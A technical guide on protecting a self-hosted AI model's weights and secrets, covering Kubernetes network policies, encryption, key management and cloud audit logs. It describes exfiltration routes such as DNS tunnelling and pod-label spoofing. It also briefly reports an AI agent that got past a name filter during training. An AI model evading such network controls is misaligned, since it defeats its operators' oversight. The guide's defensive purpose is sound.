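The upper `podSelector` selects the pods to which the policy applies. The one under `from` selects the pods that may connect to them. It has no `namespaceSelector`, so it matches only gateway pods in `serving`. A connection has to match both `from` and `ports`, so even the gateway can't reach the model pods on another port. The `egress` part allows encrypted web traffic on port 443 to a single address, which the `/32` suffix specifies. A `/24` suffix would include all 256 addresses that begin with 10.20.0.

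The gateway needs the matching permission at its own end:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway
  namespace: serving
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: gateway
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: model
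    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The ingress rule has no `from`, so it admits any source on port 8443. Clients call from anywhere, and the gateway checks their API keys. The gateway also needs egress rules of the same form for the rate-limit counter store and the log store. If the model pods use short-lived credentials, they need a rule for the service that issues those credentials.

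The last policy permits name lookup through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. Operators who block all egress often forget it, and then programs that connect by name stop working:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: dns
  namespace: serving
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
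        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
```

This lets every pod in `serving` reach the cluster's DNS server, which usually runs in the namespace `kube-system` with this label. The two selectors belong to one list item, so a pod has to match both. A hyphen in front of `podSelector` would split the item in two, and the rule would then allow connections to every pod in `kube-system` and to any pod in `serving` with the DNS server's label. The easiest way to find such a mistake is to run `kubectl describe`, which prints how the cluster has interpreted a policy.

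An intruder in a model pod can still send data out through the permitted routes. He could hide data in the pod's replies to the gateway, a risk that limits on outgoing traffic volume address. He could also use DNS. If he owns a domain, he can look up made-up names under it that contain the data, and the cluster's DNS server will forward those lookups to his server. Each lookup can carry about 150 bytes, enough for a stolen API key. The 140 GB weights file would take more than 900 million lookups, or about 11 days at 1,000 a second, which an operator should notice. The operator can close this route by configuring the DNS server to answer model pods only for internal names.

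### Testing that a forbidden connection fails

A policy that has no effect looks exactly like one that works until someone tries a forbidden connection. This command starts a temporary pod without the gateway's label and tries to reach the model:

```
kubectl -n serving run probe --rm -ti --restart=Never \
  --image=busybox -- wget --spider --timeout=3 model:8000/health
```

The operator can use it as follows, assuming that the model pods answer under the internal name `model`:

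1. Run the command before applying the policies. It should report that the remote file exists.
2. Apply the policies and run it again. It should now report that the download timed out.
3. Make the same request from inside an existing gateway pod. It should succeed.
4. From inside a model pod, try to reach any outside website by its address. The attempt should time out.

If the second attempt still succeeds, the plugin probably doesn't enforce policies. An error about a bad address means the name lookup failed, so the attempt never reached the policy being tested. Kubernetes' official tutorial, *Declare Network Policy*, follows the same sequence with a small web server, except that its successful test uses a new pod with the required label. That is risky on a live service because the load balancer usually finds gateway pods by the same label, so it may send clients' requests to the test pod,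 which can't answer them.

An attacker can exploit this too. Bufalino and colleagues found that two parts of Thanos, a monitoring program, shared a label, so an attacker inside one part could receive requests meant for the other. Anyone who can create pods in `serving` can give one the gateway's label, so the company has to restrict who can create pods there.

Timing can also make test results misleading. Whether a new policy cuts connections that are already open depends on the plugin, so restarting the pods afterwards is safest. A pod created just before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a short time. A new pod may also start with no network access because the plugin applies the rules that block traffic before the rules that allow it, so the program that fetches the weights should retry if its first attempt fails.

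### What the rules can't see

Standard network policies match traffic by address, port and label. They can't distinguish one client from another or a harmless prompt from a harmful one, because all requests reach the model over the same permitted connection from the gateway. They also can't require encryption. According to the documentation, blocking is guaranteed only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, the protocols that carry most application traffic. A network plugin may still let other protocols through, such as ICMP, which the `ping` command uses.

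The policies also don't log blocked or accepted connections. Some plugins can, and the operator should turn this logging on, because a model pod trying to reach an unknown address is one of the clearest signs of a break-in available from the cluster.

Network policies can't block traffic to a pod from its own node, the machine in the cluster that it runs on. An attacker who takes over a node can therefore reach every pod on it. Network and monitoring tools often need a setting called `hostNetwork`, which makes a pod use its node's network address instead of its own. Most plugins treat these pods' traffic as the node's and ignore policies that select them, so the example service should never use this setting for its gateway or model pods.

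Some programs open unpredictable ports. Concourse, for example, picks them from a range of about 28,000, so an operator has to either allow the whole range or change the program. The same problem can arise when a large model is split across several pods that exchange data on changing ports. Kubernetes accepts port ranges in a policy, but a plugin that doesn't support them applies the rule only to the first port.

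### The storage provider's shared addresses

The policy for the model pods works because the weights store has its own address, which cloud storage normally lacks. The provider serves all its customers from the same large ranges of public addresses, so a rule that lets a pod fetch weights from the company's storage also lets it connect to every other customer's. Such a rule would allow an intruder in a model pod to upload the weights to their own storage account with the same provider, using that account's credentials.

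A private endpoint gives the storage service an address inside the company's own network, so the network policy can allow only that address. But the endpoint may still lead to every customer's storage, so the operator has to attach a separate access policy to it that names the permitted bucket and operations. For the model pods, the policy should allow only reading from the weights bucket. It then blocks the intruder's upload both because it goes to the wrong bucket and because it is a write.

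The endpoint's policy doesn't stop someone who steals the pod's storage credential and uses it from their own computer. To prevent this, the bucket's own policy should refuse requests that don't arrive through the endpoint. Some clouds offer a broader control called a storage perimeter, which groups a company's projects and blocks copying across the boundary, even by callers with valid credentials. Either rule can lock out the company's engineers and backup programs, so the company should test it first on a bucket that holds a copy of the data.

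At Amazon's 2025 prices, a private endpoint with its own address costs about $7 a month in each data centre zone, plus $0.01 per gigabyte. Loading the weights once therefore costs $1.40, and ten pod starts a day would cost about $420 a month. Amazon also offers a free type of endpoint for its storage, but it uses the shared public addresses. The network policy then has to allow the whole range of those addresses, and only the endpoint's policy stops the intruder from reaching other buckets.

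### Cluster-wide policies

Ordinary policies only add permissions, so any developer who can create one in `serving` can undo the isolation with a single policy that allows all traffic. In a small company, it is enough to restrict who can create or edit policies there, and the Kubernetes audit log records who changed one. In a cluster that many teams share, an administrator needs rules that the teams can't override.

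The Kubernetes project is developing a resource called ClusterNetworkPolicy for this purpose. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, introduced its current version in June 2026. It combines two earlier resources and places each policy in one of two tiers, Admin or Baseline. The cluster checks a connection in this order, as Tigera's *What’s New in Calico v3.32* describes for the company's Calico plugin:

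1. It applies the Admin tier, where each rule accepts the connection, denies it or passes it on to the next stage. If several rules match, the one with the lowest priority number wins.
2. If the Admin tier hasn't decided, the ordinary policies in the namespace apply.
3. If no ordinary policy isolates the pod, the Baseline tier applies.

An Admin rule could block pods in every other namespace from reaching the example service's model pods, and no developer's policy could override it. A Baseline rule could block traffic by default in all namespaces, including new ones whose owners never write a policy.

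The resource is still in alpha, the earliest stage of a Kubernetes interface. Calico and Kube-OVN had implemented it by June 2026, and its developers aimed to release a beta around the KubeCon North America conference later that year. Google offered it as a preview on its Kubernetes service in August, for version 1.36 and later (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*). The June version renamed the `Allow` action to `Accept` and replaced the ports field, so early users should expect to rewrite their policies. The example service can reasonably wait to adopt the resource because it has only one team and one namespace.

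### Rules that use names

Unlike the example service, a gateway that forwards requests to outside AI providers has to reach them by name, and their addresses can change at any time. Cilium and some other plugins have their own rules for allowing traffic by name. The plugin monitors the pod's DNS lookups, permits the addresses returned for an approved name, and withdraws the permission some time after the answer expires.

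The Kubernetes design proposal explains that ClusterNetworkPolicy can also match domain names, but only in rules that accept outgoing traffic. Kubernetes (2025) extended name matching to the Baseline tier. This wouldn't help a namespace with a deny-all policy like the one above, because Baseline rules don't apply to isolated pods, so the rule would have to go in the Admin tier.

Name rules are easier to maintain than lists of addresses, but once the plugin has permitted an address, a pod can usually reach every site that shares it. Thousands of unrelated sites may share the addresses of a large hosting company. An intruder can look up the approved name, connect to the permitted address and request a different site. A name rule for cloud storage has the same weakness as an address range, so it doesn't replace a private endpoint. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its own agents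 had got past a name filter during training. Fixed addresses and labels are safer for model pods that need only a few internal connections.

### Model servers open to the internet

Developers of model-serving programs often assume a trusted network and leave the firewall to the user, according to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026). Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the official container image listens on all the machine's network addresses.

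In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for exposed Ollama servers by scanning Ollama's usual port on every public IPv4 address. They did this daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days when the scan failed. They counted each address that returned a valid Ollama response, then queried it for its models and version. They found 10,473 exposed servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations.

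Other totals are much larger, but they cover longer periods. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days and saw 36% of them only once. Xu and colleagues' total for the year was 152,137 addresses, more than nine times the number on the last day. A scan on any one day would find a number closer to that last-day figure. The longer totals can also count one server several times if its address changes. The daily figure, however, probably undercounts exposed Ollama servers, because Xu and colleagues couldn't see those on other ports or on IPv6 addresses.

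Professional services more often run vLLM, a server built for many users at once. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 6,077 exposed vLLM servers on 20 April 2025 by searching FOFA, an index of devices on the internet. The accuracy of this count depends on how recently FOFA had visited each address.

An exposed server can give outsiders access to other systems as well as free computing time. According to SentinelLABS, over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run functions or contact other systems. Owners also rarely update these servers. Xu and colleagues tracked servers affected by five known flaws, and at most 2.9% of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded in place by the end. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and had a flaw that can let an attacker run code. Attackers can use the version number to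 choose targets, though it doesn't by itself establish that an attack would work on a particular server.

Attackers have taken over exposed AI clusters on a large scale through Ray, a program that distributes AI work over many machines. Ray's control page requires no login because its developers assume a firewall protects it. Anyone who can reach the page can run programs on the cluster. In a 2025 campaign known as ShadowRay 2.0, a group calling itself IronErn440 used this to mine cryptocurrency on other people's clusters and spread from one to the next. When GitLab removed the group's code on 5 November, the attackers quickly moved elsewhere, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

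Oligo Security, which investigated the campaign, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when it discovered the first such campaign in March 2024. These are possible targets, so the number of victims must be smaller. Ray's maintainers dispute that the open control page is a flaw, since they never intended Ray for use outside a strictly controlled network. This is a fair description of the design, but it leaves the user's firewall as the only protection. On a Kubernetes cluster, an ingress policy that admits only the company's own pods to the control page would keep outsiders out. If attackers took over the cluster some other way, an egress policy would stop it from contacting a mining pool or attacking the next victim.

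Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded a smaller attack with InferD, a decoy that imitates AI servers. Three sources sent it a program written to collect cloud credentials, using a LiteLLM gateway feature that can start programs on the gateway's machine. An egress policy wouldn't prevent the program from running on a real gateway, but would block it from sending the credentials to the attacker's server, which wouldn't be on the list of allowed destinations. The researchers protect InferD in the same way, with an operating system rule that blocks its outgoing connections even if the decoy's software fails.

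### Time and speed

Writing the four policies takes an hour or two. Finding out what they should allow takes longer, because few companies have a complete list of the connections their software makes. An engineer could record the example service's traffic for a day, write the rules, test them in a copy of the namespace and then apply them to the model pods before the gateway. That might take two or three days, plus one for the private endpoint and its access policy. If the cluster's plugin doesn't enforce policies, the company has to replace it first, and moving to a new cluster could take a week. Afterwards, each new component needs its own rule, and forgetting one will cause a small outage.

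Network policies should hardly slow the example service down. Older plugins check each connection against the rules one by one, so checks take longer as rules are added, according to *Fleet-Scale Pod Deployment with VPC-Native Networking in Managed Kubernetes* (2026). Newer plugins use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, and look up the rule in nearly constant time however many there are. The example service has only about ten rules, so either kind should be fast enough.

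The choice of plugin can matter more. *Performance Evaluation of Kubernetes Networking Approaches across Constraint Edge Environments* (2024) compared several plugins on small computers, without testing policies separately. Between pods on the same machine, Calico and Kube-router carried over 9,000 megabits a second and used about 25% of the processor, while Cilium and Flannel carried only around 1,000 and used about 10%. If a data centre showed the same difference, a model pod would load its weights in about two minutes with the faster plugins and 19 minutes with the slower ones. Larger machines may behave differently, so a company choosing a plugin should time how long its own model takes to load.

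## Encryption of stored weights and secrets

Network policies can stop an intruder from sending the weights file out of the cluster, but the file can also leak through a discarded disk or a badly configured backup. Encryption at rest makes such a copy unreadable without the key. A thief must then also steal the key or find a way to have it used on their behalf.

### Two keys for one file

A key management service never releases its master keys, so a caller has to send the service any data that needs encrypting or decrypting. Sending a 140 GB file would be impractical, so companies use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and the master key encrypts only the data key.

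The example service could store its weights like this:

1. An upload program requests a new data key. The key management service generates one and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
2. The program encrypts the weights with the readable data key, then erases that key from memory.
3. It stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights.

A model pod reverses the process when it starts:

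1. It downloads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the key management service, along with a credential that identifies the pod.
3. The key management service checks that the pod may use the master key, records the request and returns the readable data key.
4. The pod decrypts the weights into memory and erases the data key.

The key management service handles only the 32-byte data key. The encrypted data key can safely stay next to the weights because nobody can decrypt it without the master key.

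Cloud storage can do all this automatically. AWS explains that Amazon S3, its file storage service, requests the data key when someone uploads a file and has the key decrypted when someone downloads the file. The pod then receives readable weights over an encrypted connection and needs no decryption code of its own. However, every other program that downloads the file also receives readable weights.

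If the company encrypts the file before uploading it, a downloaded copy stays encrypted until a program obtains the data key. Building and testing this might take a week. Decryption would hardly delay a pod's start. At 2 GB a second per processor core, it takes 70 seconds on one core or 9 seconds on eight, compared with 19 minutes to download the file at one gigabit per second.

### Detecting changes

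Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. With some common methods, an attacker without the key can flip a bit in the decrypted file by flipping the same bit in the encrypted file. Flipping one bit of a 2-byte weight can change its sign. The model might still run but give worse answers.

Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short value computed from the key and the encrypted data. The program that decrypts the file computes the tag again and rejects the file if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of producing a matching tag for altered data.

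The most common method of authenticated encryption is AES-GCM. Amazon S3 uses it for all uploads, according to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with Amazon S3 managed keys (SSE-S3)*. Google Cloud also prefers it, and adds a separate authentication code when it uses other methods. Full-disk encryption usually has no authentication tag, because disk sectors have a fixed size and leave no room for one.

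A company that encrypts the weights itself with AES-GCM has to split any file larger than about 69 GB, the most the algorithm can encrypt in one operation. The encryption program should include each piece's number when it computes that piece's authentication tag, or an attacker could rearrange the pieces unnoticed. Similarly, when Amazon S3 uses the key management service, it ties each data key to the name of its file by default, so decryption fails if someone attaches the key to another file.

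A tag doesn't help if the attacker has permission to upload files, because the storage system encrypts the altered weights and gives them a valid tag. RAND recommends checking weights with hashes and digital signatures as well. The example service could sign the file's hash when it finishes training the model and have every pod check the signature before it loads the weights. No one who can upload files should have access to the signing key.

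### What the clouds encrypt by default

With provider-managed encryption, the cloud provider creates the master key and controls its use. Amazon S3 has encrypted all new uploads this way since 5 January 2023, at no extra charge. Google encrypts all stored customer content, and Microsoft does the same in Azure Storage. At Google, one master key typically protects data from several customers, though each piece of data normally has its own data key.

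The customer doesn't have to do anything, but gets no new control over who can read the data. Anyone with permission to read a file receives it decrypted. Temporary download links also work as they would for an unencrypted file, according to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*. File names stay readable, so they shouldn't contain anything confidential.

Amazon's virtual disks are an exception to encryption by default, since new ones are unencrypted unless the customer has switched encryption on for the region, according to AWS's *How do I turn on automatic encryption for new Amazon EBS volumes*. The setting doesn't affect existing disks. The example service should switch it on in every region it uses because pods may keep copies of the weights on these disks.

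With a customer-managed key, the master key still resides in the provider's key management service, but the customer decides who may use it. To read the weights, a caller needs permission to decrypt with the key as well as permission to read the file. The customer also gets a record of each use of the key and can disable it in an emergency. Pods that have already loaded the weights continue to answer clients, but nobody can decrypt another copy. This also prevents new pods from starting, so the customer can't leave the key disabled for long.

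Two details can undo the benefit on Amazon's cloud. If a company chooses the key management service but doesn't name a key, Amazon creates one whose access rules the company can't change. A new encryption setting also applies only to later uploads, so the company has to copy the existing weights file over itself to apply the new setting. If the storage keeps earlier versions of files, the company also has to delete the old version.

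### Five ways to steal the weights

The table compares the two kinds of key across five routes to the weights. The comparison applies when the storage system handles the encryption and the disks are also encrypted.

| Route | Provider-managed key | Customer-managed key |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Thief can't read the data | Thief can't read the data |
| Disk snapshot shared by mistake | Amazon blocks the sharing | Recipient can't read it without permission to use the key |
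| Leaked credential that can read storage but not use the key | Theft succeeds | Theft fails |
| Compromised model pod | Theft succeeds | Theft succeeds |
| Administrator with both permissions | Theft succeeds | Theft succeeds |

Both kinds of key protect the data on a disk that someone steals from a data centre or buys after it is discarded. Google also splits stored data into chunks of at most a few gigabytes, so a thief there would have to find all the chunks as well. Few thieves are likely to get a disk out of a large provider's buildings, so the protection matters more for companies with their own machine rooms, where a repair technician may take a disk away.

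A snapshot is a copy of a virtual disk at one moment, and its owner can share it with another account or make it public. AWS customers can make only unencrypted snapshots public, and they can't share snapshots encrypted with Amazon's default key at all. If the key is customer-managed, they can share the snapshot with a named account, but that account's users also need permission to use the key, so the company would have to make two mistakes to expose the weights. The main risk is a snapshot of an unencrypted disk.

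Provider-managed encryption doesn't protect files in a storage bucket that is accidentally opened to the public, because Amazon S3 decrypts them for every visitor. If the files are encrypted with a master key in the key management service, each download request needs a valid signature, so anonymous visitors can't download them.

Suppose a reporting program's credential can read every bucket in the account, and it leaks. With provider-managed encryption, the thief can download readable weights. If the weights are encrypted under a customer-managed key that the credential has no permission to use, the storage system can't get the data key decrypted and refuses the download. This protection is the main security reason to pay for a customer-managed key, but it works only if most credentials lack permission to use the key.

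Amazon requires a program that uploads a large file in parts, as it must with a 140 GB file, to have permission to decrypt as well as encrypt. The company should therefore deny the upload program permission to download from the weights bucket, so that it can't read the stored weights.

Encrypting stored weights doesn't stop an intruder who controls a model pod from copying them. The pod must decrypt the weights to start, then keep them readable in memory for the processors, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a model with 70 billion weights. The intruder can copy the weights from memory or use the pod's credential to download the file again. The key management service can't distinguish that request from the pod's normal one. Confidential computing protects memory from whoever runs the machine, but not from an intruder inside the program that holds the weights.

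An administrator with both permissions can download the weights like any authorised user, and so can anyone who steals his credentials. An administrator with only the storage permission may be able to grant himself the other. The intruder in the CrowdStrike case gave himself administrator permissions in much the same way.

The key and the storage are truly separate only if different people control them. Google recommends keeping keys in a separate cloud project from the cluster that uses them. In a team of five, two people could manage the key project and the other three the storage. Having two key managers means an urgent repair doesn't have to wait when one is on holiday.

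### Secrets in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can store the example service's own secrets, such as database passwords, in objects called Secrets and pass them to the pods that need them. It displays each value in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. For example, `mydata` becomes `bXlkYXRh`.

By default, Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted in its database, etcd, according to Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest*. Anyone who obtains a copy of the database can read them all, unless the underlying disk or the backup is encrypted. Operators who run their own clusters turn on encryption with a configuration file that lists one or more methods. Kubernetes uses the first method for new data and tries the others when it reads old data. If the first method is `identity`, which means no encryption, Kubernetes still stores new Secrets unencrypted despite the configuration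 file.

Existing Secrets stay unencrypted until something writes them again. An administrator can rewrite all of them with one command:

```
kubectl get secrets --all-namespaces -o json | kubectl replace -f -
```

To check the result, the administrator can read a Secret directly from etcd. An encrypted Secret begins with `k8s:enc:`, followed by the name of the method.

The simplest encryption methods keep the key in a file on the machine that runs the Kubernetes API server. This protects the secrets in a stolen copy of the database, but an intruder on that machine can read the key. If Kubernetes uses envelope encryption with an outside key management service, the intruder needs access to that service too. The Kubernetes documentation advises against AES-CBC, an older method without built-in tamper detection, and recommends AES-GCM only for operators who replace the key automatically, at least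 every 200,000 writes.

The large clouds do some of this for their customers:

| Managed Kubernetes | On by default | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS | Envelope encryption of all data in the Kubernetes API, from version 1.28 | Customer-managed key |
| Google Kubernetes Engine | Encryption of the underlying storage | Second layer for Secrets with a customer-managed key |
| Azure Kubernetes Service | Encryption of the underlying storage | Second layer for Secrets with Microsoft's key or the customer's |
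| CoreWeave Kubernetes Service | Envelope encryption for clusters created after 24 June 2025 | – |

Customers with older clusters at CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in graphics processors, have to rewrite their Secrets once. The optional layer on Google's service uses AES-CBC to encrypt the Secrets themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Encrypt secrets at the application layer*. The known attack on AES-CBC is probably less of a concern here, because it requires someone to submit altered data repeatedly and observe how the system reacts, which a thief with an offline copy of the database can't do.

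Anyone with permission to read Secrets through the Kubernetes API receives them decrypted, whichever encryption method the cluster uses. So does anyone who can create a pod in the same namespace, because the new pod can load the namespace's Secrets. The company should give both permissions to as few people as possible.

### Forgotten copies

Files and Secrets are normally decrypted when they are read from encrypted storage, so each place that receives them has to encrypt them again. Backup programs often fail to do this. A program that backs up a cluster through the Kubernetes API receives the Secrets decrypted, according to AWS's *Default envelope encryption for all Kubernetes API Data*. An unencrypted backup would expose every password that is encrypted in the cluster's database.

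Copies of the weights accumulate too. Pods may save the weights on their machine's disk to start faster next time, and Amazon's encryption of the Kubernetes API doesn't cover those disks. A developer may also build the weights into a container image, the package from which Kubernetes starts a container. Anyone who can download the image can then get the model. Deleting the weights in a later build step doesn't help, because images consist of layers and the earlier layer still contains them.

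Engineers also copy models to laptops for testing, despite RAND's advice to keep weights on secure servers. Reducing each weight from 2 bytes to half a byte shrinks the example service's model to 35 GB, which fits on most laptops. The smaller model usually answers a little worse, but it would still be worth stealing.

Weights files are easy to find because they are large. An engineer can list every file over 10 GB in the company's buckets, disks and image stores, delete the unnecessary copies and encrypt the rest. The search should include files split into parts, since developers often store large models that way. A 43-character key could be anywhere, including an old chat message, so replacing secrets regularly is safer than searching for every copy.

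### Losing the key

If the company loses the master key, it loses the weights and every backup encrypted with that key. Providers therefore delay key deletion. Google lets customers cancel the deletion during a waiting period, after which nobody can recover the data. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a cluster whose customer-managed key has been deleted can't be restored. If the customer has only disabled the key, AWS recommends re-enabling it within 30 days.

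Kubernetes keeps in memory what it needs to decrypt Secrets, so a cluster can run normally without its master key until the API server restarts. An engineer might delete a key that seems unused, see no errors and discover the mistake only after the next restart. It is safer to disable the key first, restart everything that might depend on it and wait a few weeks before deleting it.

An intruder who can manage keys could exploit this dependence by scheduling the deletion of the master key and demanding money to cancel it. An intruder could also overwrite a company's files in Amazon S3 with copies that only the intruder can decrypt, using an option that lets callers supply an encryption key with each upload. Since April 2026, Amazon has disabled this option by default for new buckets.

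A backup encrypted under another key and stored in a separate cloud account with different administrators protects the weights against accidents and extortion. RAND recommends regular backups of weights in secure locations. The extra copy costs about $3 a month at Amazon's 2025 storage price of about $0.023 per gigabyte.

### Changing the key

When a company rotates a master key, the key management service creates a new version for encrypting and keeps the old one for decrypting. The weights file doesn't change, and its data key stays encrypted under the old version until the company re-encrypts it. AWS's *About data encryption* points out that envelope encryption lets the company re-encrypt the data key without re-encrypting the file.

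Rotating keys doesn't protect copies already taken. A thief who has the readable weights doesn't need a key. A thief who has the encrypted file and the readable data key can still decrypt that copy after the company changes both keys in its own storage. If the thief has the encrypted data key and a credential that is allowed to use the master key, the company must also revoke that permission, because the old version of the master key still decrypts the data key after rotation.

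Regular rotation still limits how much data depends on one version of the key, and some customers or regulators require it.

### The price

The example service could use three customer-managed keys, one each for the weights, the logs and the Kubernetes Secrets. Amazon charges $1 a month for each key, so the three cost $3 a month at first, plus $0.03 per 10,000 requests to the key management service after the first 20,000 a month. A key's first two rotations raise its monthly price, according to AWS China's *Amazon Key Management Service Pricing*. If each rotation adds another $1, the three keys eventually cost $9 a month. Google charges less, about $0.06 a month for each key version in the lowest price category of Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*, but customers keep paying for old versions until they destroy them.

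The number of requests depends on how programs read and write files. If a pod downloads the weights in 8 MB pieces, and each piece requires a separate decryption request, one start takes 17,500 requests. Ten starts a day would take 5.25 million requests a month and cost about $16. Logs could cost more. If the example service saved each of its million daily calls as a separate encrypted file, the 30 million requests a month would cost about $90. Grouping the calls into one file a minute would reduce this to a few cents.

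Amazon also offers a bucket key, which the storage system reuses for a limited time instead of contacting the key management service for every file. AWS says this can cut request costs by up to 99%. But the record of key use then shows only the bucket, not the individual file. Since the weights matter most, the example service could pay the $16 for a detailed record of their use and choose a bucket key for the logs.

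Staff time costs more than the keys. An engineer might need a day to create the keys, set the permissions and re-encrypt the existing files, and another day to test that a pod still starts and that a credential without permission to use the key fails. Searching for forgotten copies could take two more days the first time. The search is probably worth repeating whenever the company releases a new model, because people make new copies then.

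## Cloud audit logs

Encryption doesn't stop a thief whose stolen credential has permission to read the weights. A log can record the read, so the company can discover it and trace the credential. But on all three large clouds, the company has to enable this logging first.

### Four records and their defaults

The example service needs four kinds of record, because each covers actions that the others miss:

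- Changes to the cloud account, such as a new key, a new permission or a deleted disk.
- Reads of stored objects, such as the weights file.
- Actions in the Kubernetes control plane, the part of the cluster that accepts commands. Examples are starting a pod, reading a Secret or opening a shell inside a running container.
- Calls to the model, with or without the text of prompts and answers.

The table shows what each cloud records if the customer changes nothing. The last row applies to models that the cloud provider hosts.

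| Record | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the account | On, kept 90 days | On, kept 400 days | On, kept 90 days |
| Reads of stored objects | Off | Off | Off |
| Kubernetes control plane | Off | Changes on, reads off | Off |
| Calls to hosted models | Depends on the endpoint | Off | Off |

CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, keeps a free, unalterable 90-day history of changes, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. A company can keep records longer by creating a trail, which delivers them to its own storage. Trails record requests for individual files, which count as "data events", only if the company selects them, and the free history never includes them, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. With the default settings, a thief could therefore download the weights without CloudTrail recording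 the request.

A customer-managed key partly fills this gap. Trails include calls to the key management service by default, according to AWS's *Logging management events*, so they record which identity had the weights decrypted. This indirect record usually lacks the caller's IP address. It also disappears if someone excludes key management events from the trail, which companies do because these events are so numerous.

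Google records reads in Data Access logs, which are off by default for everything except BigQuery, its data analysis service, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Even when they are on, Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* notes that resources open to the public generate no audit logs. If an engineer opened the weights bucket to everyone by mistake, the audit logs would show who had changed the permission but not who had downloaded the file. Customers can also exempt chosen accounts from Data Access logs, which then wouldn't record reads by an intruder who took over one of those accounts.

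Azure's activity log records changes but generally not reads. Reads go to separate resource logs, which the customer has to switch on for each resource, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Fetching a secret from a key vault counts as a read, so by default a thief who fetches a database password from one leaves no record.

The free retention periods can be too short when a break-in is discovered late. A company that relies on them on AWS or Azure and discovers a break-in after 100 days has lost the record of the first ten. Google's cloud has kept records of changes for 400 days since at least 2019, so the company would still have those records there. Google keeps Data Access logs for only 30 days unless the customer extends the period.

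Log entries also take time to arrive. AWS typically delivers an entry within 5 minutes, and Microsoft within 3 to 20 minutes. Google's entries usually appear sooner. An operator on any cloud should measure the delay by reading a test file and timing how long the entry takes to appear.

### Kubernetes and the model itself

Amazon and Microsoft don't deliver the control plane's audit log until the customer asks for it. Google records changes to the cluster by default but not reads, so listing all the Secrets leaves no entry. A company that runs its own cluster has to write an audit policy, which sets how much Kubernetes records about each type of request. The most detailed setting records the content of requests and responses, which would copy Secrets into the log in readable form. For Secrets, the policy should record only who made the request and when.

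What CloudTrail records by default for calls to hosted models on Amazon Bedrock depends on the endpoint. Calls to the older endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, mostly appear in the free history, without the prompt, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Calls to the newer `bedrock-mantle` are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record unless the customer selects them (AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*). Recording the text requires a separate invocation log, which is off by default and doesn't work for `bedrock-mantle`, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. An intruder who uses `bedrock-mantle` therefore leaves much less evidence, and companies that don't need that endpoint can forbid its use.

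None of this helps with the example service's own model, because the cloud provider treats the model pods as ordinary programs and requests to them as ordinary network traffic. The gateway therefore has to write the invocation log. For each call, it should record the time, the client, an identifier for the key (never the key itself), the source address, the number of input and output text tokens, and whether the model or a filter refused the request. The model pods should also count the requests they receive. If the pods answered 1,010,000 requests in a day and the gateway forwarded 1,000,000, someone may be bypassing the gateway.

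### From a file read to a person

Suppose the example service has switched on data events for its weights bucket and finds this entry. The values are invented, the field names are Amazon's, and the less useful fields are left out:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-14T02:17:43Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.50",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.18.5",
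  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/release-tool/upload",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2"
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "example-weights",
    "key": "model-70b.safetensors"
  },
  "additionalEventData": { "bytesTransferredOut": 8000000 }
}
```

`GetObject` is a request to download a file or part of one. The request came from an address outside the company's network at 2:17 in the morning. The caller was using a role, a set of permissions that users and programs can take on for a limited time. This role belongs to the program that publishes new models, which has no reason to download old ones. An engineer could trace the read like this:

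1. Find every entry with the same `accessKeyId` and add up the bytes. If there are 17,500 entries of 8 MB each, the caller took the whole 140 GB file.
2. Look for the event that issued this key. The prefix `ASIA` marks it as temporary, so someone obtained it by taking on the role, an action called `AssumeRole`. This can have happened up to 36 hours before the read, according to Netskope, a security company that published a similar trace.
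3. Read the identity in the `AssumeRole` entry. Here it is a user called `jana`, with a permanent access key and no second login factor.
4. List everything else that either key has done, especially creating keys or accounts and changing permissions.
5. Check the company's own records for where Jana's permanent key is stored. Suppose it is on her laptop and on one build server.

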